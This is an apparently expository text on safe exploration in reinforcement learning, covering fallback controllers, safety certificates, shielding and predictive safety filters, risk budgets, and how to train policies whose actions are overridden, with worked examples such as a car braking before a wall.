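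A fallback should be ready before exploration begins, so it has to learn from old records, a teacher or a simulator. Records of careful operation contain few emergencies and little variety. Luo and colleagues had less than a year of records from a conventional controller that kept many settings constant. Neural networks trained on these records often predicted from the state alone, without using the actions. Although the team had about ten times as much data from the conventional controller, they eventually trained only on BCOOLER's own exploratory data, which would not be available to a fallback that must be ready before exploration.

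A simulator can supply the missing emergencies, but its results apply to the real system only to the extent that the two are similar. The usual precaution with either source is to use pessimistic estimates. BCOOLER, for example, has ten networks and adds the standard deviation of their predictions to the average when it checks an upper limit. If the limit on water temperature is 45 °F and the networks predict 44 on average with a standard deviation of 1.5, BCOOLER uses 45.5 and rejects the action. This precaution fails when all the networks make the same mistake, as they may in states far from their data.

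*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of learned safety values, names two further obstacles. Good estimates need many samples, and networks can lose what they learned earlier. Both make it hard to guarantee safety when real attempts are limited.

### Learning to go back to the start

If a learner can always return to its starting state, it has done nothing irreversible to that state. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea with two policies that take turns. A task policy attempts the task, and a *reset policy* earns reward for bringing the system back to a starting state. Both learn from the same experience.

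Before the task policy takes each action, the program looks up the reset policy's estimated value for that action. If the value is below a threshold, the reset policy takes over. A person has to reset the system only if the reset policy fails a set number of times in a row.

In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 reduced these manual resets by 78 percent without making learning take longer. On a simulated task of pushing a puck, the method needed half as many manual resets as ordinary training and eventually reached the same reward. A simulated running robot on a cliff needed about a tenth as many and ended with a much higher reward, partly because it wasted less time at the bottom.

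These results show fewer accidents, but they fall well short of guaranteeing safety. If the reset reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the reset policy's value is the estimated probability of a successful return. With a threshold of 0.4, the learner could therefore take actions with an estimated 60 percent chance of failing to return. The estimates are also least reliable at the start. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the learner cannot avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one. That may be acceptable when a puck falls off a table, but not when a helicopter crashes. The method also treats all manual resets as equally bad, so breaking a wine glass counts the same as pushing a block out of reach.

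Software often has a ready-made reset, since a program can save a snapshot of its files and restore it after a mistake. Restoring the snapshot doesn't undo effects outside it, such as an email or a payment that has already gone out.

### Combining several fallbacks

A state is recoverable if at least one fallback can rescue the system from it, so a designer can enlarge the set of recoverable states by adding fallbacks. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Rabiee and Safari, 2025) combines designed fallbacks with one that a neural network learns. Its method, RLBUS, simulates every fallback from the current state. The state counts as recoverable if at least one simulated run stays within the limits and ends in a small set of states that a designed fallback keeps the system inside. Once the network has brought the system into such a set, the designed fallback takes over.

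The network can begin with random behaviour without endangering the system. If it performs badly, its simulated runs fail and it adds few or no states to the region, which grows as the network improves. During training, the reward for each simulated run reflects the run's smallest safety margin, much as it does for the fallback of Hans and colleagues.

Combining fallbacks creates a new danger. For example, a car that could pass an obstacle on either the left or the right may hit it if it alternates between the two. RLBUS therefore uses only one fallback while the system is outside the region where the task policy may act, and switches fallbacks only at that region's border.

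Rabiee and Safari tested the method on a simulated pendulum with two designed fallbacks, one for the upright position and one for a lean of 90 degrees. The best position for the task was a lean of about 46 degrees, which neither fallback covered. After 100 training episodes, the learned fallback's region had grown to include it. RLBUS earned more reward than the two designed fallbacks alone, and neither version violated the limits during training, while an unprotected learner violated them repeatedly. But the pendulum has only two state variables, and the guarantee depends on knowing its equations of motion.

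Yun and colleagues applied a similar idea to systems with up to ten state variables. A linear controller holds the system inside a small certified set, and a learned policy steers the system there as fast as possible, because a run counts only if it arrives before the simulation ends. The learned policy needs no certificate of its own, since the simulation checks whether it succeeds from each state. In tests that included a quadrotor flying loops, the method kept every run safe and outperformed every method they compared it with. The proof again assumes known equations without random disturbances.

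### How to obtain a certificate

Simulation is one of several ways to certify a fallback. The methods differ in what the designer must know and in how the work grows with the number of state variables.

| Method | What it requires | How the cost grows |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability analysis | Known dynamics, bounded disturbances | Exponentially on a grid |
| Lyapunov function | Known dynamics, a suitable function | Moderate to high when automated |
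| Barrier function | Known dynamics, a suitable function | Cheap to use, often hard to find |
| Simulation at each step | A small certified set, accurate forecasts | Mostly with the length and detail of the simulation |
| Statistical test | Runs that represent actual use | Mainly with the level of safety required |

*Reachability analysis* works backwards from the forbidden states. Suppose x in the earlier example must not exceed 10. If x is above 9, even the strongest correction may not keep it from exceeding 10 at the next step, because 1.2 × 9 − 1 + 0.2 = 10. The analysis therefore lowers the limit to 9. The next round lowers it to 8.17 and the one after that to 7.47, and with further rounds it approaches 4. The result is the largest invariant set that any policy could achieve. For continuous motion, the corresponding calculation solves a Hamilton-Jacobi equation, usually on a grid. With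 100 grid points per variable, two variables need 10,000 points, six need a trillion, and ten need 10²⁰, which is far more than any computer can hold in memory.

A *Lyapunov function* assigns each state a number that never rises under the fallback, like the energy of a pendulum with friction. If the number starts below some level, it stays below it, so the states below that level form an invariant set. According to Hobbs and colleagues, sum-of-squares optimisation can find such functions automatically if the dynamics are polynomial. The sets are often ellipsoids, which fit box-shaped limits badly in many dimensions. The largest circle that fits in a square fills 79 percent of it, but the largest ball that fits in a ten-dimensional cube fills only 0.25 percent.

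A *barrier function* b is positive or zero inside the certified set and negative outside. A simple safety condition is that b may lose at most, say, 10 percent of its value at each step, so it can never fall below zero. The difficulty is finding a function for which a permitted action can always meet this condition. For the diving helicopter, height alone does not work. At 15 metres and a descent of 20 metres per second, the height is still positive, but the fallback needs 20 metres to pull out. A suitable function subtracts the stopping distance:

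b = height − (descent speed)² / 20

In this state b is −5, which correctly marks the helicopter as lost. b stays constant while the fallback brakes fully, so a helicopter with positive b can always pull out. This formula was easy to derive because the motion has only two variables.

Checks during operation can also replace an advance proof that the fallback is safe. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, proved that their system remains safe even if both the main controller and the fallback sometimes issue unsafe commands. Designers can therefore use fallbacks that work well but are hard to analyze mathematically. In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks kept groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding.

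A statistical test needs no equations, but its result holds only for the conditions tested. It also becomes impractical if every action has to pass it. With an allowed risk of 1 in 100,000 per step, the 3/n rule requires about 300,000 simulated recoveries without a failure before each action.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) avoids this by calculating the uncertainty directly. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an error estimate to each prediction, learns the dynamics from data. The program then forecasts a range of possible recoveries at once, and a stricter safety level requires no extra samples. But the method takes a linear fallback and its invariant set as given. Computing that set requires prior knowledge of the dynamics near the resting point, so the method mainly extends an existing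 certificate.

### When stopping is not safe

For a car or a helicopter that can land, the small certified set often consists of states at rest, but an aeroplane cannot stop in the air. Hobbs and colleagues describe a flight in May 2016 in which a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected that the aircraft was about to crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

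After such a recovery, the aircraft is still moving and needs a safe path to follow. Hobbs and colleagues suggest circling for aeroplanes and safe orbits for spacecraft. An aeroplane flying at 50 metres per second and banked at 30 degrees traces a circle about 880 metres across, so the fallback needs at least that much clear space. The fallback must also steer the aeroplane back on course, because a slight gust is enough to push it off the circle. Circling uses fuel, so the circle is no longer invariant once the state includes the fuel level. A spacecraft can coast in orbit without using fuel.

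In medicine, stopping a treatment can cause harm. A program that controls an insulin pump might respond to falling blood sugar by stopping the insulin. This helps briefly, but a patient with type 1 diabetes who gets no insulin for many hours can develop a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood. A better long-term fallback is a steady dose set by a doctor, plus an alarm. Even that dose can be wrong during illness or after heavy exercise.

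Some theoretical work avoids these difficulties by assuming an *emergency stop*, an action available in every state that ends the episode without harm. The learner then needs no invariant set and only has to recognise danger one step ahead. The assumption is reasonable for a light robot arm bolted to a bench, which halts almost at once when the power goes off, but not for an arm holding a heavy load above somebody, because it may drop the load.

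## Deciding when the fallback takes over

Once a fallback has a certificate, the system still needs a way to decide, many times a second, whether the task policy may act. An override that comes too late is useless, and one that comes too early keeps the learner from trying anything new. Nearly all methods apply some version of the same rule before every action:

1. Read the current state and the action that the task policy proposes.
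2. Predict the state that this action would lead to.
3. Check that the fallback could bring the system from that predicted state into an invariant set without a forbidden event on the way.
4. If so, carry out the proposed action. If not, carry out the fallback's action.

The check starts from the predicted state because the fallback may have to act from there next. Checking only the current state would reveal the danger one step too late.

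### A car heading for a wall

Suppose a car on a dry road is 12 metres from a wall and moving at 10 metres per second. The controller acts every 0.1 seconds. The fallback brakes at 5 m/s², so it needs v²/10 metres to stop from a speed of v. The task policy proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s² at every step.

One step of acceleration covers 10 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 1.01 metres and raises the speed to 10.2. That leaves 10.99 metres, and the fallback would need 10.2²/10 = 10.40 metres to stop, so the action is allowed. A second step of acceleration would leave 9.96 metres at a speed of 10.4, and the fallback would need 10.82 metres to stop, so the action is blocked and the fallback brakes the car.

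If the fallback kept control, the car would stop 0.59 metres from the wall. But the rule is applied again at every step, so the task policy can regain control. The table shows the steps where something changes.

| Time (s) | Distance to wall (m) | Speed (m/s) | Distance left after accelerating (m) | Stopping distance then (m) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 12.00 | 10.0 | 10.99 | 10.40 | Allowed |
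| 0.1 | 10.99 | 10.2 | 9.96 | 10.82 | Override |
| 1.3 | 2.35 | 4.2 | 1.92 | 1.94 | Override |
| 1.4 | 1.96 | 3.7 | 1.58 | 1.52 | Allowed |
| 1.5 | 1.58 | 3.9 | 1.18 | 1.68 | Override |

After 13 steps of braking, the car is slow enough for one more burst of acceleration. It then stops 5 centimetres from the wall and creeps forward in short bursts until it is about 1 centimetre away. The rule only prevents a collision, so a designer who wants the car to keep half a metre away has to put the forbidden region half a metre in front of the wall.

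### Why safety carries over from step to step

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) proves by induction that the rule keeps a system in a recoverable state at every step, and therefore safe indefinitely.

At the start, the system is inside the invariant set, so its state is recoverable. Now suppose the state is recoverable at some later step. There are two cases:

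- **The proposed action passes the check.** The system moves to the state that the check examined, and that state is recoverable.
- **The proposed action fails the check.** The fallback acts instead. Since the current state is recoverable, the fallback has a safe path from it into the invariant set. Its action moves the system one step along that path, and the rest of the path is still available. If the system was already in the invariant set, it stays there.

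In both cases the next state is recoverable, and the same argument applies to the following step. A recoverable state is never forbidden, so no forbidden event ever occurs.

The proof makes no assumption about the task policy, so it holds even if that policy is an untrained neural network or always proposes the worst possible action. Only the fallback and the prediction need to be checked, so the rule suits a learner, whose policy keeps changing.

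The assumptions about everything else are strong. Bastani requires known, deterministic dynamics and accurate perception of obstacles. The invariant set must really be invariant under the fallback, and the system must start inside it. The controller must finish the check before the action is due. The check examines states one step apart, so it must also account for what happens between them. The car moves about a metre in each 0.1-second step, so a check that looked only at its position at each step could miss a thin post.

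If disturbances affect the system, the fallback must either succeed against every disturbance within the assumed bound or succeed with a high enough probability. The same induction works in both cases, but in the second it guarantees safety only with some probability, and the risks of the separate steps add up.

Bastani tested the rule on a simulated cart that had to move right while balancing a pole. The fallback consisted of a learned policy that brought the pole upright and a linear controller that kept it there. On runs of 200 steps, the length used in training, the task policy was safe without the overrides, which only reduced its reward somewhat. On runs of 1,000 steps, the same policy moved the cart well, but its probability of staying safe was close to zero. The overrides raised that probability to 100 percent. The proof did not strictly cover this test, because Bastani calculated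 the invariant set from an approximation of the cart's equations.

### Five ways to build the check

The general rule does not specify how to determine whether a state is recoverable. The designs below differ in how much of this work they do before operation and how much during it. Some change the proposed action only as much as necessary instead of replacing it.

The *Simplex architecture* is the oldest of them. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used it to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update controllers while the system was running. It has an unverified high-performance controller, a simple safe controller and a monitor that switches between them. The basic idea is that nobody has to know whether a command is correct, as long as the safe controller could still cope with the result.

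*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common switching condition. The designer calculates the farthest the state can move in one time step and shrinks the recoverable set by that margin. The monitor switches to the fallback as soon as the state is outside the smaller set. This check is quick, but it ignores the proposed action, so the monitor may take control from a task policy that was about to brake anyway. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) sorts switching rules into three groups: formulas derived in advance, fixed precomputed sets, and proofs produced on demand.

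*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) points out that in the traditional design, the fallback then keeps control permanently. That makes sense when a switch means that the new controller has failed its test. But a learner would be unable to explore after its first mistake, so safe exploration needs a way to hand control back to the learner.

Alshiekh and colleagues introduced *shielding from a formal model* to reinforcement learning in 2018. The designer supplies a finite model of the environment and a safety rule in formal logic, and an algorithm works out in advance which actions are safe in which states. *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) gives their two requirements: the shield must always be correct with respect to its definition of safety, and it must interfere as little as possible.

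Suppose a warehouse robot uses one unit of charge per step, whether it moves a metre or waits, and must never run out of charge away from its charger. The algorithm first marks the states in which the robot is stranded. It then marks every state from which all actions lead to a marked state, and repeats this step until it finds no more. The unmarked states are those in which the robot has at least one unit of charge per metre to the charger. At 4 metres with 5 units left, the robot may wait or move closer. Moving away would leave it with 4 units at 5 metres, so the shield blocks that action. The result is exact for the model, but each added variable multiplies the number of states, and a continuous quantity such as speed must first be divided into intervals.

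*Model predictive shielding*, Bastani's method, avoids this work by simulating the fallback only from the state it needs to check at that moment. It needs only the fallback and a small invariant set in advance. A later variant, Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding, searches for the recovery path with the highest reward. Another, Robust Model Predictive Shielding, handles random disturbances. *Approximating Safety Feedback* credits it with probabilistic guarantees of recovery, but Goodall and Belardinelli write that it relies on heuristics that break the safety guarantee.

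A *predictive safety filter* does not simulate a fixed fallback. It searches for any sequence of actions that would bring the system into a small safe set within N steps. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, formulate this as an optimisation problem:

minimise ‖u₀ − u_proposed‖ over u₀, u₁, …, u_N₋₁

such that the predicted states stay within the limits and the last one lies in the safe set

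The system carries out only u₀ and then solves the problem again. If the proposed action is safe, the filter leaves it unchanged. If the search finds no plan at some step, the filter returns to its last successful plan and re-solves it over the remaining steps. At the end of that plan, a local controller takes over inside the safe set. Because the filter can combine actions freely, it may find rescues that a fixed fallback misses, such as steering round the wall instead of braking.

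A *barrier function filter* also makes the smallest sufficient change, but checks only one step ahead. For the car, a suitable barrier function is the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance, which is 2 metres at the start. The condition from the previous section lets this value fall by at most 10 percent per step.

The methods therefore treat the same car differently. In the first step, model predictive shielding and the predictive safety filter both let it accelerate, which uses up 1.41 of its 2 metres of spare room. The barrier filter allows a loss of only 0.2 metres and makes the car brake at about 4 m/s². In the second step, model predictive shielding brakes at the full 5 m/s², while the predictive filter brakes at 2.1 m/s², which is just enough. This gentler braking uses up all the remaining room, so the car then has to brake fully until it stops. The barrier filter is the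 most restrictive at first and also the smoothest.

| Method | Prepared in advance | Calculated at each step | Effect on an unsafe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | Safe controller, recoverable set | Whether the state is inside a smaller set | Switches controllers |
| Shield from a formal model | Safe actions for every state of a finite model | A look-up | Blocks or replaces it |
| Model predictive shielding | Fallback, small invariant set | A simulation of the fallback | Replaces it |
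| Predictive safety filter | Small safe set with a local controller | A search for a rescue plan | Smallest sufficient change |
| Barrier function filter | Barrier function | A one-step optimisation | Smallest sufficient change |

Reachability analysis can supply the recoverable set for the first method or the barrier function for the last. Schoellig and colleagues explain that its result takes a lot of computation to produce but little to use. The predictive filter needs little computation in advance but more in use. If the dynamics and limits are linear, its search is a standard problem with fast solvers. Otherwise the problem is generally nonconvex, so a solver can return a poor plan or fail to find one even when one exists. Model predictive shielding avoids this difficulty because it simulates a fixed fallback, so it is often the simpler choice when a good fallback is available.

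### When the dynamics are unknown

All these checks depend on predictions, but a learner often does not know the equations of motion. Goodall and Belardinelli's recovery-based shielding learns them during exploration. It uses one Gaussian process per state variable to predict how much that variable will change in the next step and to estimate the prediction's uncertainty.

For each proposed action, the method predicts the states that would result from taking that action and then following the fallback for up to N steps. Uncertainty carries over from each step to the next, so the range of possible states may widen. The method approximates the possible states at each step with a Gaussian distribution and draws an ellipsoid around its mean, several standard deviations wide. If every ellipsoid lies within the safety limits and the last one lies inside the invariant set, the action goes ahead.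 Otherwise the fallback acts.

A state counts as recoverable at risk εₜ if this sequence, including the proposed action, succeeds with probability at least 1 − εₜ. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that a run of T steps then satisfies

P(violation during the run) ≤ ε₀ + ε₁ + … + ε_T

The induction above applies here, with a small risk of error at each step. The sum of these risks is an upper bound on the overall risk, even if errors at different steps are related.

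The theorem takes the fallback and its invariant set as given and requires the run to start inside that set. Applying it to a learned model adds three assumptions:

- The true dynamics and the fallback respond smoothly enough that a small change in their inputs cannot cause an arbitrarily large change in their outputs.
- The Gaussian processes are well calibrated, so their stated uncertainty covers their actual errors with high probability.
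- The clouds are close enough to bell curves for the method to ignore their skewness and heavy tails.

Goodall and Belardinelli tested the third assumption on 5,000 simulated samples per forecast. The samples passed at most steps of the cart-pole and mountain car tasks. In the tasks with obstacles, they failed the skewness test at every step from about the twelfth to the twentieth. The deviations were small, and with so many samples the test detects even slight ones. But the theorem concerns rare events in the tails, where small deviations matter most.

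The ellipsoids may also be too narrow. Their default width of 3.82 standard deviations is meant to contain 99.99 percent of the possible states. That is about right for one variable, but in four dimensions an ellipsoid of that width contains only about 99.4 percent of a normal distribution. The shortfall matters less when there is a single straight boundary to avoid, because only error in the direction of that boundary counts. With several boundaries and many forecast steps, the real risk per step could be higher than the theorem's figure.

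The experiments compared the method with two forms of model predictive shielding, which had exact equations and no noise, and with two ordinary constrained learners, which had neither a model nor a fallback. One of the learners, PPO-Lag, subtracts a multiple of the cost from the reward. The table gives the average reward and the probability of staying safe at the end of training for four of the ten tasks, over five training runs each.

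| Task | Gaussian process shield | Dynamic model predictive shielding | CPO | PPO-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 91.3; 1.000 | 81.2; 1.000 | −30.4; 0.995 | 73.2; 0.884 |
| Cart-pole with a target speed | 30.7; 1.000 | 65.1; 1.000 | 152.0; 0.980 | 171.0; 0.811 |
| Obstacle in the way | 22.9; 1.000 | 20.2; 1.000 | 15.3; 0.939 | 34.2; 0.000 |
| Hopping robot | 1,000; 1.000 | 1,000; 1.000 | 1,005; 0.976 | 624; 0.000 |

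The new method was fully safe at the end of training on all ten tasks. On seven of them, it earned or tied for the highest reward among the fully safe methods. Full safety can greatly reduce reward, though. On cart-pole, CPO earned five times as much reward with a 2 percent chance of failure.

The hopping robot's perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the shield overrode the task policy at every step. The reward included one point for every step without a fall, and the robot stayed upright for the full 1,000 steps without ever hopping under the control of its learned policy. The shield always intervened because the invariant set was tiny compared with the robot's normal range of motion, so nearly every state counted as unrecoverable. Better predictions alone would not have helped, and Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that systems like this need better fallbacks and larger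 invariant sets.

### Dividing a risk budget

The theorem limits the sum of the risks, so the designer has to decide how to divide the total among the steps. If a run of 1,000 steps may have a violation probability of at most 0.05, an equal division gives each step 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000.

Suppose the forecast of where the car will stop has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres. After the first acceleration, the expected gap to the wall is 59 centimetres. If this one decision could use the whole allowance of 0.05, a gap of 1.64 standard deviations, or 33 centimetres, would be enough. With an allowance of 0.00005, the gap has to be 3.89 standard deviations, or 78 centimetres. The check therefore rejects the acceleration, although its risk is only about 1 in 600.

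An equal division also requires a known end. For a run of unlimited length, the allowances must shrink quickly enough to add up to a finite total. One suitable series is

εₜ = 6ε / (π²(t + 1)²)

which adds up to exactly ε because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6. The similar series that Goodall and Belardinelli give as an example lacks the 6, so it uses only a sixth of the allowance. With ε at 0.05, the full series gives these values for the car:

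| Step | Allowed risk | Standard deviations | Gap required (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.030 | 1.9 | 38 |
| 10 | 0.00030 | 3.4 | 69 |
| 100 | 0.0000030 | 4.5 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 0.00000003 | 5.4 | 108 |

The series allows more risk per step than the equal division for the first 24 steps and less afterwards. The learner is therefore allowed to take its largest risks at the beginning, when its model is least accurate. By the millionth step, the required gap has grown to only 7.5 standard deviations, but the allowed risk is about 1 in 33 trillion. No amount of data could show that the errors still follow a bell curve that far from the centre.

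Both ways of dividing the allowed risk among steps cause more overrides than are needed to stay within the total. They reserve an allowance for every step, including the many when the system is in no danger, and do not transfer the unused part to other steps. Methods that track the risk or cost of a run so far, such as *RECREG* and the method of Wendl and colleagues, can use the allowance more flexibly.

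Checking such small risks by simulation takes too many samples, as the previous section showed. Goodall and Belardinelli simulated only 5,000 rescues per action on the cart-pole task, with a look-ahead of 20 steps, and a single check took 36 seconds, compared with 1.7 seconds for their direct calculation.

### Where the check goes wrong

The most dangerous error is an overconfident prediction. Suppose the car's brakes deliver 4.5 m/s², but the check uses 5. The check allows the first acceleration as before, but the car now needs 11.56 metres to stop and has only 10.99. It hits the wall at about 2.3 metres per second, although the braking estimate was off by only a tenth. A pessimistic check that used 4.5 would have allowed no acceleration, and the car would have stopped in time. The error would be much larger on a wet road, which a later section covers.

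A learned model is most likely to be overconfident early, when it has little data. Goodall and Belardinelli's learner violated the safety limits early in training, before its model was well calibrated, and the perfect safety record in their table describes only the end of training. This is a serious weakness, because early steps can be as irreversible as later ones. The violations do not contradict the theorem, which applies only once the calibration assumption holds. Until then, the learner needs some other protection. It could collect its first data under the fallback alone, but it would then learn only about the states the fallback visits.

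Wabersich and Zeilinger build a safety margin into the plan. Their filter plans for the expected path, and they assume that the true path lies in a tube around it. The tube widens with every predicted step, so the filter tightens the limits further for each later step. The tube has to contain the true path with the required probability, so this method also depends on a reliable estimate of the model's error.

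The harm done by too short a look-ahead depends on how the check treats the end of the look-ahead. Bastani's check rejects any state from which the fallback does not reach the invariant set within the look-ahead. With a look-ahead of one second, it would reject every state in which the car is moving faster than 5 metres per second, because the car could not stop in time. This is safe but restrictive. In Bastani's experiment, a look-ahead of zero kept the cart inside the invariant set, where it hardly moved.

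A check that only requires one second without a collision would let the car accelerate three times, to 10.6 metres per second at 8.91 metres from the wall. The fourth attempt would fail the check and the fallback would brake, but the car would still hit the wall at 4.8 metres per second. The three accelerations would pass the check because each predicted collision would lie just beyond the end of the forecast. Requiring the forecast to end in an invariant set prevents this.

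Delay has a similar effect. If the brakes respond a tenth of a second late, the car travels another 1.02 metres at 10.2 metres per second. It had only 0.59 metres to spare, so it hits the wall at about 2 metres per second. The remedy is to predict the state the car will be in when the fallback gains control, allowing for delays in sensing, calculation and brake response.

The check can take too long to compute. With 1,000 data points, Goodall and Belardinelli's check took 0.7 seconds for a look-ahead of 5 steps and 6.5 seconds for 100 steps. A simulation can be paused during the check, but a real pole of the same size, released 3 degrees from vertical, would pass the 12-degree safety limit in about half a second. Bastani suggests a time limit after which the check counts as failed, so the fallback takes over. This is safe because the previous step established that the fallback can rescue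 the system from the current state, but if the check always runs out of time, the task policy never acts.

An unexpected disturbance can also push the system out of the recoverable region. Model predictive shielding then still applies the fallback, but without a guarantee. A predictive safety filter may have no solution to its optimisation problem, which leaves it without an action to apply. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, solve this by letting the plan violate the limits at a penalty. The filter first finds the smallest possible violations, then picks the action closest to the proposed one that does not increase them. Relaxing the limits does not by itself ensure that the system ever returns to the region where the original filter works. Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore also tighten the limits along the plan and use a barrier function at its end.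 This guarantees a gradual return under their model and from a limited set of states.

Finally, control can switch back and forth rapidly, which is called *chattering*. Take the one-variable system from the previous section, x′ = 1.2x + u + w, and a task policy that always proposes u = 1. The check allows this action as long as x is at most 2.33, since the next value is then at most 4 even under the worst disturbance. Above 2.33, the fallback applies u = −1. With no actual disturbance, the system repeatedly takes one step at u = 1 and then three to five steps at u = −1, although a steady action of about −0.47 would hold x at 2.33. The state never leaves the invariant set, but on a real machine such abrupt switching causes wear and may excite vibrations that the model leaves out.

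In *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023) attribute chattering in predictive filters to minimising the change to the next action alone. The car, for example, braked gently for one step and then had to brake fully. Their filter minimises the changes over several future steps, so it starts to correct earlier. On a small quadrotor, this reduced chattering by more than a factor of four and kept the safety guarantee.

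*Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) instead blends the outputs of the two controllers with gradually changing weights, which makes the transition smoother. But the average of two safe actions can be unsafe, for example when the controllers steer round an obstacle on opposite sides, so the blended action must pass the same check as any other proposed action. A simpler remedy is to return control to the task policy only at a larger safety margin than the one that triggers the fallback. The fallback then keeps control for longer each time, and the task policy gets fewer chances to act near the boundary.

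## Training a learner whose actions are overridden

The check in the previous section keeps the system safe whatever the task policy proposes, but it doesn't train the task policy. Reinforcement learning assumes that the learner observes the results of its own actions. An override violates this assumption because the system carries out a different action from the one the learner proposed.

Take Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows action a in state s. After each step, it moves the estimate a little towards a target:

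target for Q(s, a) = r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

Suppose the car from the previous section proposes to accelerate towards the wall, but the fallback brakes instead and the car slows down safely. If the learner records this as the result of accelerating, it learns that accelerating towards a wall is harmless. Recording it as the result of braking leaves the old estimate for accelerating unchanged, and that estimate may be far too high. A check that is still learning sometimes lets dangerous actions through, and Goodall and Belardinelli warn that the task policy can then get stuck proposing them because they once brought a high reward.

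Even while the fallback keeps correcting the learner, constant overrides usually reduce its reward, and a policy that relies on them is especially dangerous when the check makes a mistake. The check may also be temporary. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* that it may need resources that exist only during training, such as heavy computation for planning.

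### Four ways to score a rejected action

The simplest approach treats the override as part of the environment. *Recovery RL* (2020) uses a task policy that pursues only reward and a recovery policy that leads the system away from danger. According to Goodall and Belardinelli, *Recovery RL* records the task policy's proposed action as if the system had carried it out. The target above keeps the same form, but r and s′ result from the fallback's action.

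SAILR, by Wagener and colleagues, ends the learner's episode at the override with a final reward of −1, although the fallback carries on and brings the system to safety. SOOPER, by Wendl and colleagues, also ends the learner's episode there, but its final reward is a pessimistic estimate of the return the fallback would earn from that state. RECREG, by Goodall and Belardinelli, gives the rejected action a value of zero and then makes an ordinary update for the action the fallback took.

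In a small example, a delivery robot proposes a steep shortcut, and the check rejects it. The robot could instead choose a permitted route of its own, or the fallback could take over and finish the trip. The table gives the value each treatment assigns to the shortcut and what a fully trained learner then does. The pessimistic estimate is 1 below the fallback's true value.

| Treatment of the override | Own route 6, fallback 4 | Own route 3, fallback 5 | Own route −3, fallback −5 |
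|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the environment | 4; takes own route | 5; proposes shortcut | −5; takes own route |
| End with a penalty | −1; takes own route | −1; takes own route | −1; proposes shortcut |
| End with the fallback's pessimistic value | 3; takes own route | 4; proposes shortcut | −6; takes own route |
| Value zero | 0; takes own route | 0; takes own route | 0; proposes shortcut |

In the middle column, the robot learns under two of the treatments to propose a forbidden action to get the fallback's help. A learner that can copy the fallback doesn't need to do this, since it would earn 5 by itself. The problem therefore arises mainly early in training, or when the fallback has actions that the learner lacks.

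The last column shows why the sign of the rewards matters. If every step has a negative reward, a value of zero makes the rejected action look better than any permitted one. RECREG therefore requires non-negative rewards, and SAILR assumes rewards between 0 and 1. In episodes of fixed length, a designer can make the rewards non-negative by adding the same constant to each, which doesn't change which policy is best. If episodes can end early, the constant also rewards the learner for prolonging them. SOOPER avoids this problem but needs a forecast of the fallback's future reward as well as its future cost.

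Treating the override as part of the environment is the simplest approach, and it can work well in practice. *Recovery RL* reports tests in six simulated domains and on a physical robot that used camera images to avoid obstacles. Its method traded off successes and violations 2 to 20 times more efficiently than earlier methods in simulation, and 3 times more efficiently on the robot. The earlier methods trained for the task and for safety jointly, so the result supports using a separate policy for each. It is weak evidence about the update rule, because *Recovery RL* also learned about dangerous regions from offline data before it began the task.

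Goodall and Belardinelli also object to how *Recovery RL* checks actions. It estimates an action's risk by assuming that the current mixture of task policy and overrides continues afterwards. A safe action can therefore look dangerous because the task policy still takes unsafe actions, which leads to unnecessary overrides. RECREG instead estimates the risk if the fallback policy chooses every later action.

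### When the overrides are switched off

Of the four methods, only SAILR comes with a guarantee for the task policy on its own. Wagener and colleagues define failure as entering an unsafe state, which the system can never leave and where it earns no reward. SAILR overrides a proposed action if taking it and then following the fallback has a higher risk of failure than following the fallback at once, by more than a threshold η.

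Suppose the system reaches a state where even the fallback fails with probability 0.30, and the learner's proposed action would raise this to 0.31. A fixed limit of 0.10 would reject everything the learner proposed there, although the fallback is hardly safer. With η = 0.02, the action goes ahead and the learner can keep exploring.

An unsafe state earns zero and an override earns −1, so the learner has an even stronger reason to avoid overrides than accidents. A policy that does nearly as well as possible in this altered problem will rarely propose an action that the check would reject. Suppose its total reward there is within ε of the best possible. Wagener and colleagues prove that, without any overrides,

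probability of failure ≤ q + (σ + η)/(1 − γ) + ε

reward lost ≤ 2p/(1 − γ) + ε

q is the estimated risk of using the fallback from the start, and σ allows for risk estimates that are not fully cautious. The loss is relative to the best safe policy, and p is the probability that this policy would trigger an override. Later steps count less in the probabilities of both failure and an override.

These bounds are loose. With γ at 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, a policy can earn at most 100 points. The first bound adds ε to a probability, so a policy that falls one point short of the best has no safety guarantee. To add only 0.01 to the risk, the trained policy must come within 0.01 points of the best, which is a ten-thousandth of the maximum. The second bound allows a loss of 20 points if the best safe policy would trigger an override with probability 0.1.

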